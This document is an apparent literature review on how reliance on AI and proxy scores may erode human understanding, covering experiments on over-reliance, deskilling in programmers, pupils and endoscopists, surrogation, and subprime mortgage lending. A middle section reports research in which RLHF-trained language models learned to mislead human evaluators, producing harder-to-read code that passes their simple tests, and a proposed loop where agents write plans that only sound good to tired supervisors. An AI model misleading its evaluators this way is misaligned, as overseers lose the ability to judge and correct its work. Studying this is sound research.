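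In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A chatbot was available beside each puzzle. On about half of the puzzles, hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

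In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 46% without a chatbot, 71% on puzzles where the chatbot was right, and 32% where it was wrong. If the chatbot was right on half of the puzzles, people with it averaged about 51%, slightly more than people without it. Worryingly, their confidence rose by 12 points, about twice the gain in accuracy, and did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

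Shaw and Nave also gave participants a two-minute reasoning test. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher had odds of following a wrong answer that were about three quarters lower. In the second, with 485 people, test scores didn't predict who followed wrong answers. In the pooled data from all three experiments, higher scorers were again less likely to follow them. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, since people who trusted it more followed wrong answers more often in the first two experiments and in the pooled data. These results support the first link only weakly, because reasoning ability isn't the same as understanding a particular line of work, and nothing in the design changed anyone's ability.

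Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested people with a language model chosen because it got nearly all the answers wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and people could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people with access to it declined 6%. In the last experiment, wrong advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised confidence from about 30 to 76 and reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%.

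Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, this cannot be sensible delegation. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and someone who can't remember the film has little to lose by asking. The fall from 28% to 10% is better evidence of a problem, because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right alone. These experiments don't compare people of different skill, so they can't measure *a*. They do suggest that people can end up giving a machine's answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. The claims manager who can quote a score to the regulator has less reason to go back to the files than one who has to say "I don't know".

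Money and feedback both reduce over-reliance. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a bonus for right answers plus immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answer after each one. It also notes that such prompt, unambiguous feedback may be uncommon, and least likely where over-reliance is most worrying. For example, an insurer may wait years to learn that a settlement was unfair.

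### Experts who refuse good advice

Much of the older research found that people trusted machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even after seeing it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This works to weaken the feedback loop, because people turn away from a machine when they see its errors. But they have to be able to see them, and in this study the researchers showed participants the results, so nobody needed to understand the subject to see that the model was wrong.

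Logg and colleagues found that people who make forecasts professionally gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews similar evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis.

These results fit the first link quite well, though they can look like an answer to the worry about over-reliance. They still imply that people who know less rely more, but a different group is making the mistake.

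It is harder to tell whether reliance depends on how much people understand or on how much they *think* they understand. Chen's tutors were no more skilled than the panel but were more willing to overrule the machine. If reliance depends on perceived understanding, a radiologist who has lost skill without noticing will keep overruling the AI as often as before. She will make more errors, but she will not rely on the AI more. Declining understanding would then increase reliance only among people who notice that they no longer understand the work.

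Experts don't understand every part of their job equally well. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to familiar or unfamiliar languages to vary understanding among otherwise similar experts.

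### From advice to scores

Nearly all of these experiments concern advice about one case, which a person can accept or reject on the spot. A quality score for a whole department is different because head office may impose it and tie budgets to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, comes somewhat closer, since the AI supplied an estimate of risk. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had put in the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate. The opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Because the residents who followed the wrong estimate had read the image correctly, their reliance belongs in the model's r₀, the reliance that remains even when understanding is complete,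 and retraining would do little to reduce it.

The experiments are also short. They record reliance over a set of cases, while the loop concerns people whose understanding of a job declines over months or years. An insurer could run the missing test by randomly assigning managers either to keep reading files for a year or to stop, then letting all of them decide how many files to check before they sign off on the score. If the managers who had stopped reading chose to check fewer, *a* would be above zero for the people and the kind of proxy in the loop.

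## Studies of whether reliance reduces understanding

The insurer could use the same experiment to test the second link. At the end of the year, it would give every manager new files to judge without the score. If the managers who had stopped reading did worse, then *b*, the understanding lost over a period of reliance, would be above zero. Nobody has run this experiment, but researchers have run shorter ones on programmers and school pupils, and have compared doctors' unaided work before and after their clinics introduced AI. All of these studies concern the practice route. The evidence on the proxy route comes from accounting experiments and from language models that researchers trained to win people's approval.

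### Programmers learning a new library

In the most careful test of the practice route, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

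The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. That is 15% of the available points, although the paper describes it as 17%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap appeared both among programmers with a few years' experience and among those with seven or more. Those with AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a small difference that could easily be chance. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

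The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they supervise AI-written programs. The median programmer ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how the library worked before their program would run. This could plausibly explain the gap, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to break down the results by type of question.

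They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers with AI into six patterns of use:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
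| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. The programmers chose their own pattern, and those who asked about concepts might have learned Trio well anyway, so these scores don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. Typing out the AI's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it, so any benefit probably came from thinking about the code and not from spending longer on it.

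None of the programmers knew Trio at the start, so the experiment is evidence about one part of skill erosion, the failure to learn, rather than about forgetting. They also received a flat fee of $150 and had no job that depended on the library, so they may have read the code less carefully than someone who expected to maintain it.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, pupils practised maths problems and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with their notes and textbooks, some with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor version of it. The tutor version had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints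 instead of answers.

During practice, pupils with the standard chatbot did 48% better than pupils with only their books, and pupils with the tutor did 127% better. In the exam, pupils who had used the standard chatbot did 17% worse than pupils without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as pupils without AI, so the tutor avoided most of the harm, but the improvement in practice did not lead to better exam results. The tutor both withheld answers and gave more accurate help than the standard chatbot, so the trial can't show which difference protected the pupils.

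A teacher who judged learning by practice scores would have wrongly preferred the standard chatbot to the textbooks. The pupils who used the chatbot learned less while their practice scores, the proxy for their learning, went up, so the two routes through the second link operated at the same time.

A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), also found that people's performance with AI overstated what they could do afterwards without it. After losing access to the AI, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items per minute, against 3.86 for people who hadn't. However, participants chose whether to ask for help. If weaker solvers asked more often, some or all of the 11% gap would have existed without AI.

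AI-written help can also teach people. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received maths hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. The gains from ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints did not differ significantly. This is compatible with the Turkish result because the participants received help designed for teaching and were compared with people who had no help. The pupils in Turkey could ask for the answer, and were compared with pupils who had a textbook.

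Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Bastani and colleagues tested whether the people who learned less then relied on AI more. They could easily have done so by offering everyone one more task after the quiz, with AI available, and counting how often each group used it. Because they had assigned AI at random, a difference between the groups would have shown that earlier reliance led to later reliance, and the quiz scores would have suggested whether lost learning was the reason.

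Other evidence is weaker. Shen and Tamkin cite a semester-long observation by Poitras and colleagues in which students who were worse at coding sought AI help more. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full cycle for education, in which reliance on AI reduces effort and confidence and so increases dependence. The paper illustrates the cycle with 49 essays by students at three schools in Switzerland. In 39 of the essays, students linked reliance on AI to less thinking. The essays are students' opinions, not test results, and the paper acknowledges that the evidence for the connection that closes the cycle is weak.

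### Endoscopists after the AI is switched off

Doctors who have already mastered a task provide a better test of forgetting. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

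Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period.

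The drop in the detection rate may not mean that doctors forgot their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a seasonal pattern, a longer trend or a change in the patients could also explain it, since nobody assigned the periods at random. The possible change in the patients concerns me most. If doctors tended to switch the AI on for people they expected to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

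The review found no other direct study of whether doctors lose skill after exposure to AI. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 now provides one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

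| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI but kept no clear benefit after it was withdrawn. Their apparent gain from the first phase to the last mostly reflects a change in who performed the colonoscopies, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp across all 13 endoscopists were 0.95 times as high after AI was withdrawn as before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is well below that range, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in the Norwegian clinics.

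Both results could be right. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it and lost little skill by using it. The inexperienced ones gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline limited to growths smaller than 5 mm, and the trial had no group of endoscopists who worked without AI throughout. Still, the trial compared each doctor with their own earlier performance, and it covered a longer period and more than three times as many colonoscopies as the other study. Together the two studies are weak evidence that experienced doctors lose their skill within months.

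One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, noted that some people would ask why any loss of skill matters, since AI still finds more cancers overall. The expert answered that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised. By that reasoning, lost skill matters most for the errors that doctors are there to catch.

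### When a measure replaces the strategy

The handlers who made the low offer with perfect paperwork were gaming the score, and they knew that the score was not the same as a fair settlement. Accounting researchers have studied managers who stop noticing this difference. Choi, Hecht and Tayler use the term *surrogation* for when a manager comes to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. Suppose the insurer wants to keep its customers by treating them fairly, and uses a satisfaction survey to measure whether it does. A manager who surrogates starts to think that the strategy is to get high survey scores. Given a choice between fairer settlements and a friendlier telephone script that raises the scores slightly more, she picks the script.

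In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler ran experiments in which participants acted as managers and were paid based on either one measure of the company's strategy or several. Participants paid on a single measure were more likely to confuse it with the strategy, an error called surrogation. This is likely because having several imperfect measures makes it easier to see that none of them is the strategy itself. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation.

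Surrogation could explain why a manager who still has all her skills fails to notice that a score is misleading, and so keeps relying on it. If she thinks the score is the goal, she has no reason to compare it with anything else. She may be able to recognise an unfair settlement but never ask whether the settlements are fair.

The result on several measures also makes the claims manager's second score seem less foolish. A second score could help if it went wrong in different cases from the first, and if she remembered why she had ordered it. It would help less if both scores went wrong in the same cases, as Catalini and colleagues expect when similar AI systems check each other. But the experiments used short, simplified tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a manager who used to handle claims would lose sight of fairness after years of reading dashboards.

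### Training a model to win approval

Researchers can train a language model to score well on a proxy and measure how far the proxy diverges from its target. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. The reward model is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness.

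Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models were small and are now several generations old. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators each had three minutes and access to the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators saw answers from before and after the training but weren't told which were which.

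| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. On the programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer per item after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazier. In a separate comparison, models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness gave more right answers and misled people far less when their answers were wrong.

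In the programming task, evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Because evaluators couldn't follow the code, they had to depend on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. Both links of the loop appear here within minutes, since people who understood the program less relied more on a proxy, and the proxy hid the errors. But this account comes from examples and evaluators' comments, not from an experiment that varied the code's readability.

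The question-answering results are in doubt. Wen and colleagues claimed that the misleading answers emerged from ordinary training practices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain much of the effect. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000, and the reward model received none of the passage. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the model could reliably earn a higher reward only by arguing more convincingly.

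Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and added a prompt to reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. They tried this in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They found a milder version of the same flaw in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model to see in full. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers also cut texts short, and that a reward model without the passage is a realistic stand-in for people who have no time to read it.

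I think the critics are right that the study is weak evidence of how often well-run training misleads people. But the flawed version is a good model of the insurer. The program that computes the quality score has no information about whether a settlement was fair, just as the reward model had no passage to check answers against. A handler can raise the score only by improving what the program measures. When the reward model had the full passage, the easiest way to earn a reward was apparently to answer correctly, and the proxy improved along with its target.

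Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. Mitchell and colleagues combine the two routes. They argue that people who supervise AI agents for long periods become tired and lose skill, so they approve plans that only sound good. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agents will produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which make careful supervision harder still. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have no data on a system in which it has occurred.

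### A changed person or changed evidence

One way to distinguish the routes is to remove the machine and have people judge ordinary work. The programmers who had used AI did worse on a quiz they took without it. Wen's evaluators would presumably have judged the original model's answers as well as before, because only the model had been trained. Surrogation is an intermediate case, since the manager keeps her skills but no longer applies them to the right question.

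Recovery also differs between the routes, although the two-equation model uses a single recovery rate, *p*. Reading files can restore a manager's lost judgement, but this may take years. Reading doesn't make a corrupted score accurate again, so someone has to replace the score or check the work in another way, though a good manager can drop a bad score in an afternoon.

Little is known about how long the losses last. Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. The Turkish exams followed practice in the same session. Neither study shows whether participants were still worse off a month later, or whether they could have caught up with a little study. The Polish study covers only the three months after AI was introduced, so it doesn't show whether detection later recovered. In Norway, experienced endoscopists showed no loss in their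 last phase of the trial, which fell on average about a year after they joined. Damage from a misleading proxy, whether a model or a score, lasts as long as people keep using the proxy.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period but is observational. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records more strongly showed a pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of two major international student contests. Among recent users who reached one of these contests, those whose records had shifted further towards this pattern did better than the others when working without AI. The paper's interpretation is that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. That could well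 be right, though ambitious programmers probably differ from the rest in many other ways.

Better evidence will be hard to get from existing records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data on real AI use can run to millions of observations but contain no measure of learning, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Long experiments are also difficult because people don't like giving up the tool. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Over a year, a comparison group like that would disappear. Yet long experiments matter because the loop depends on slow losses of skill. An accounting firm discussed later discovered how much skill its staff had lost only after it gave up the software.

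The Turkish tutor is the only design here that a randomised trial has shown to avoid most of the loss. Asking for explanations looked just as good among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but they chose to do it and were not assigned to do it. Help of this kind would address only the practice route. If the insurer's AI asked the claims manager for her own settlement figure before showing its draft, she might keep her judgement, but the low offer with perfect paperwork would still score well.

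## Ten years of mortgage records: lenders who stopped learning about borrowers

US subprime mortgage records show lenders relying more and more on a few numbers over ten years, a far longer period than any of the experiments on AI assistance covered. A subprime borrower is, roughly, someone with a recent credit problem such as a missed payment. In the late 1990s, lenders usually kept the subprime loans they made and lost money if borrowers stopped paying. By 2006, they sold most of these loans through *securitisation*, in which a firm bundles thousands of loans into a pool and sells investors the right to the payments, so the investors bear the loss when a borrower defaults. The share of new subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

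A draft of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argued that lenders who sold their loans stopped finding out about their borrowers. The published version (2015) argues instead that lenders ignored whatever they did not have to report to investors. The two versions agree on most of the evidence, but the difference matters for the feedback loop because a lender that ignores information may still know it, in which case its understanding has not declined.

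### Why a lender would choose to know less

*Hard information* is anything about a borrower that an outsider can verify. The main example is the FICO credit score, a number between 400 and 900 that ranks people by their chance of missing a payment, or worse, in the next two years. It doesn't include income or assets. Another example is the loan-to-value ratio, which is 90% for a $90,000 loan on a $100,000 house. Both are proxies for the borrower's chance of repaying.

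*Soft information* is what a loan officer can learn but cannot prove to an outsider. For example, an officer may learn that the borrower's employer is about to lay people off, or that the appraiser inflated the value of the house. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a press release about the study, gives another example, a large expense that the borrower expects soon.

In the model by Rajan and colleagues, the lender sees the hard information for free and can pay to obtain the soft information. Paying is worthwhile for applicants with middling scores, since a very good or very bad score is enough to decide on the loan. If investors trusted the lender to screen borrowers carefully and paid a high price for the loans, the lender could skip the screening, lend to everyone with the right score and collect the same price. Investors expect this, so they pay only what an unscreened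 pool is worth, and the lender has no reason to screen.

Whether a lender interviews applicants can depend on the share of its loans that it sells. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an interview costs $500, and one applicant in ten has a problem that only the interview would reveal and that would cost the lender $20,000. If the lender keeps all its loans, the interview saves it an average of $2,000 per applicant. If it sells a random 60% of them at a price that ignores the interview, the saving falls to $800, which is still more than the interview costs. If it sells 80%, the saving is only $400, so the lender stops interviewing. Rajan and colleagues prove that the full model also has such thresholds. The lender collects soft information when it sells few enough of its loans and relies entirely on hard information when it sells nearly all of them.

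In the model, the lender knows that a credit score is not the same as a borrower's reliability, so this is not surrogation. The investors know that the pools have become worse, and they pay less for them.

### Interest rates and defaults

To test the model, Rajan and colleagues used records of about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans for first-time home purchases. If lenders were using soft information, borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio would often pay different interest rates. They did in 1997, when the score and ratio explained only about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006, the score and ratio explained almost 50%.

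Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score. The spread shrank by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores. Standardised contracts could also have this effect, but Rajan and colleagues still found the pattern after allowing for changes in other loan terms.

In the published version, Rajan and colleagues found that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This is the best evidence against the idea that lenders relied on credit scores more because the scores had improved. Better scores should have made interest rates predict default more accurately.

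Rajan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still kept most of their subprime loans. It used the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other recorded features to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They applied it unchanged to later loans. The draft gives these results:

| Year of loan | Variation in interest rates explained by score and loan-to-value ratio | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
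|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 20% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 18% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 32% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 40% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 48% | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 50% | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Defaults fell between 2001 and 2003 as average credit scores rose, but they fell much less than they should have, given how good the borrowers looked on paper. The gap between predicted and actual defaults grew every year and was widest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Anyone watching only the default rate would have missed this gap and thought that lending was getting safer.

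### Whether lost information explains the gap

Rajan and colleagues compared loans with full documentation of income and assets against loans with little or none, because soft information should matter more when there are fewer documents. For this comparison they refitted the model each year on all earlier loans. Among loans from 2006, the model underpredicted defaults by 20.1 percentage points where documentation was low and by 9.8 points where it was full. The two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same postal areas, so local house prices can't easily explain the difference. In 2001 and 2002 the errors for the two kinds were about the same size, so whatever caused those early errors did not depend on documentation.

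They also ran a placebo test, applying the same method to years when securitisation was still low and the model should have worked. For low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

House prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the later defaults. To account for this, Rajan and colleagues added to the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known when the loan was made. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for loans from 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for loans from 2006, so about half of it remained. The adjustment made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, because prices were still rising.

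The original model was wrong by 25.5 points for loans from 2006. Refitting had already reduced that error, so the half that remains after the second adjustment is only about a quarter of the original. Securitisation may have caused some of the error that refitting removed, because the refitted model was fitted to data from several years in which lenders sold most of their loans. House prices may also explain more of the error than the test suggests. Their effect was estimated mostly from years of rising prices, and borrowers may respond quite differently once they owe more than the house is worth.

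In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), Kiefer and Mayock tested default models on millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including years after 2008 when investors had almost stopped buying pools of mortgages from private firms. The models still failed on loans from years other than those they were fitted to, and so did a machine-learning method. They therefore call the securitisation explanation "unsatisfying" for their period. They think instead that the link between borrowers' recorded features and what later happens to jobs and house prices changes from one period to the next.

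Kiefer and Mayock are right that a failing model isn't enough to show that lenders stopped learning. But their measure also counts it as a failure when a model predicts too many defaults, whereas the theory of Rajan and colleagues is that the model will predict too few, most of all where soft information matters. The case for lost information rests on that pattern and on the interest rates, and Kiefer and Mayock's objection explains neither.

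Comparisons between sold loans and kept loans give mixed results. *Securitization and Mortgage Default* (Elul, 2015) found that prime adjustable-rate mortgages, which went to borrowers with better credit, became delinquent at a 30% higher rate when lenders had sold them into private pools. In the basic estimates for subprime loans, the sold loans defaulted less. *Securitization and Loan Performance* (2014) found that one large national mortgage bank put less effort into screening loans it was likely to sell, which is more direct evidence for the second link than interest rates provide. Yet the loans the bank kept performed worse than the ones it sold, possibly because buyers could usually return a loan that defaulted within three months, so the worst loans may have ended up back with the bank.

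### Ignoring what they knew

In the draft, lenders don't collect soft information. In the published version, Rajan and colleagues find that lenders came to base interest rates only on what they reported to investors and ignored other information relevant to default. Lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the reported features even when unreported ones suggested a weaker borrower.

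A lender who behaves like this resembles the claims handler who pays a low offer with perfect paperwork. Someone at the lender may know that the loan is bad, but investors lose understanding by the proxy route, because they see a good score that no longer means what it used to. The lender loses understanding only if its staff stop asking the questions. These cases can't be told apart by their interest rates, because an officer who knows about a coming layoff and ignores it charges the same rate as one who never asked.

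Neither version shows that loan officers lost skill. The rates stopped reflecting information about particular borrowers, but an officer who stopped interviewing applicants for a month could presumably start again. An officer who had approved loans by score for ten years might not be able to, but the records contain nothing on how well officers could judge an applicant.

### Whether the loop closed

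A feedback loop would also require that this loss of information led lenders or investors to rely on scores even more, which Rajan and colleagues did not test. In their model, selling a larger share of loans makes the lender learn less, but that share is a fixed input, so learning less cannot change it.

Their account of the real market also starts from outside causes, none of which required anyone to have become worse at judging borrowers. Investors' demand for pools of loans surged after 2000. The US Treasury had been buying back its 30-year bonds, and it issued no new ones between August 2001 and February 2006. Lenders also liked selling loans because it freed up capital for more lending.

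The mortgage record is therefore fairly good evidence for the second link, since reliance grew for reasons unconnected with what lenders knew. It provides no evidence for the first link. It also fails the common-cause test, because securitisation both made investors depend on verifiable numbers and removed the lender's reason to look beyond them.

Still, losing experienced loan officers could close the loop by leading a lender to sell more of its loans. A lender that knows its borrowers well can make money by keeping good loans that investors undervalue. Once it has let its experienced loan officers go, it knows no more than the investors do and may as well sell everything. Researchers could test this by checking whether lenders that lost loan officers for an unrelated reason then sold more of their loans. Rajan and colleagues could not, because they had no data on how much each lender sold.

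Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's grade the different slices of a mortgage pool. The lower slices absorb losses first, which protects the slice with the top AAA grade. Agencies that had noticed loans were getting worse should have demanded more of this protection in the pools where the default model was most wrong. In pools from 2005 and 2006, the amount of protection had hardly any relation to the size of the model's errors. The agencies had either missed the decline in loan quality or chosen to overlook it, and investors went on using their grades.

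So reliance on the proxy persisted while the proxy got worse, as the loop requires, but there is no sign that reliance grew for that reason. The surge in defaults eventually reduced it, after most of the damage had been done. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's changed its default model to give less weight to the credit score and raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

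### When everyone expects house prices to rise

Lenders and investors may both have believed that house prices would keep rising. A lender with that belief has little reason to interview borrowers, because a borrower in trouble can sell the house and repay the loan. An investor with the same belief has little reason to ask what the lender knows. Lenders would then screen less while investors bought more loans, without either change causing the other.

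Rajan and colleagues cite work by Gerardi and colleagues that supports this. Market participants could have anticipated how strongly a fall in prices would raise foreclosures, but analysts' reports suggest that they thought a fall was unlikely. The bad loans that lenders kept are also consistent with this explanation. A lender who knew which loans were bad would have tried to sell those and keep the rest, but neither Elul's subprime results nor the data from the single mortgage bank show this pattern.

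*The risk of relying on reputational capital* (Frankel, 2009) describes New Century Financial, one of the largest subprime lenders, which failed in 2007. A bankruptcy court examiner found no change over time in how the firm did business, even though new subprime loans were visibly getting worse. That finding is hard to reconcile with a lender gradually giving up screening, but it is consistent with one that had always followed a formula. However, from 2004 New Century made many more interest-only loans, which were likely to work out only if house prices kept rising.

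The house-price test does not rule out this explanation, because it removes the effect of actual price changes on defaults but not the effect of expected price changes on lenders' standards. Lenders who expected prices to rise could have stopped screening in 2003, and the model would then have underpredicted defaults while prices were still going up. Shared optimism would also make rates more alike among people with the same score, since lenders would see less reason to charge a riskier borrower more. Optimism explains less well why the bank screened loans less carefully when it expected to sell them, because optimism about house prices should have affected the loans it kept just as much. Incentives and optimism probably both contributed.

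### Removing ratings from the rules

Credit ratings played a similar role for banks and investors. Before the crisis, many regulations referred to them, for example by allowing a bank to hold less capital against a highly rated bond. The Financial Stability Board (2010), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, concluded that these rules had given ratings an official "seal of approval". In its view, this had helped make banks and investors less able to assess credit risk themselves.

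This officially endorses the second link and, unlike the mortgage study, refers to a loss of ability. But it is a judgement by regulators, with no measurement of how well banks could assess risk before and after. *FSB Launches Peer Review On The FSB Principles For Reducing Reliance* (2013), the Board's announcement as reprinted by Mondo Visione, says only that the rules had reduced firms' incentives to develop such a capacity. That is a weaker claim, because a firm with less incentive to develop its analysts might still have good ones.

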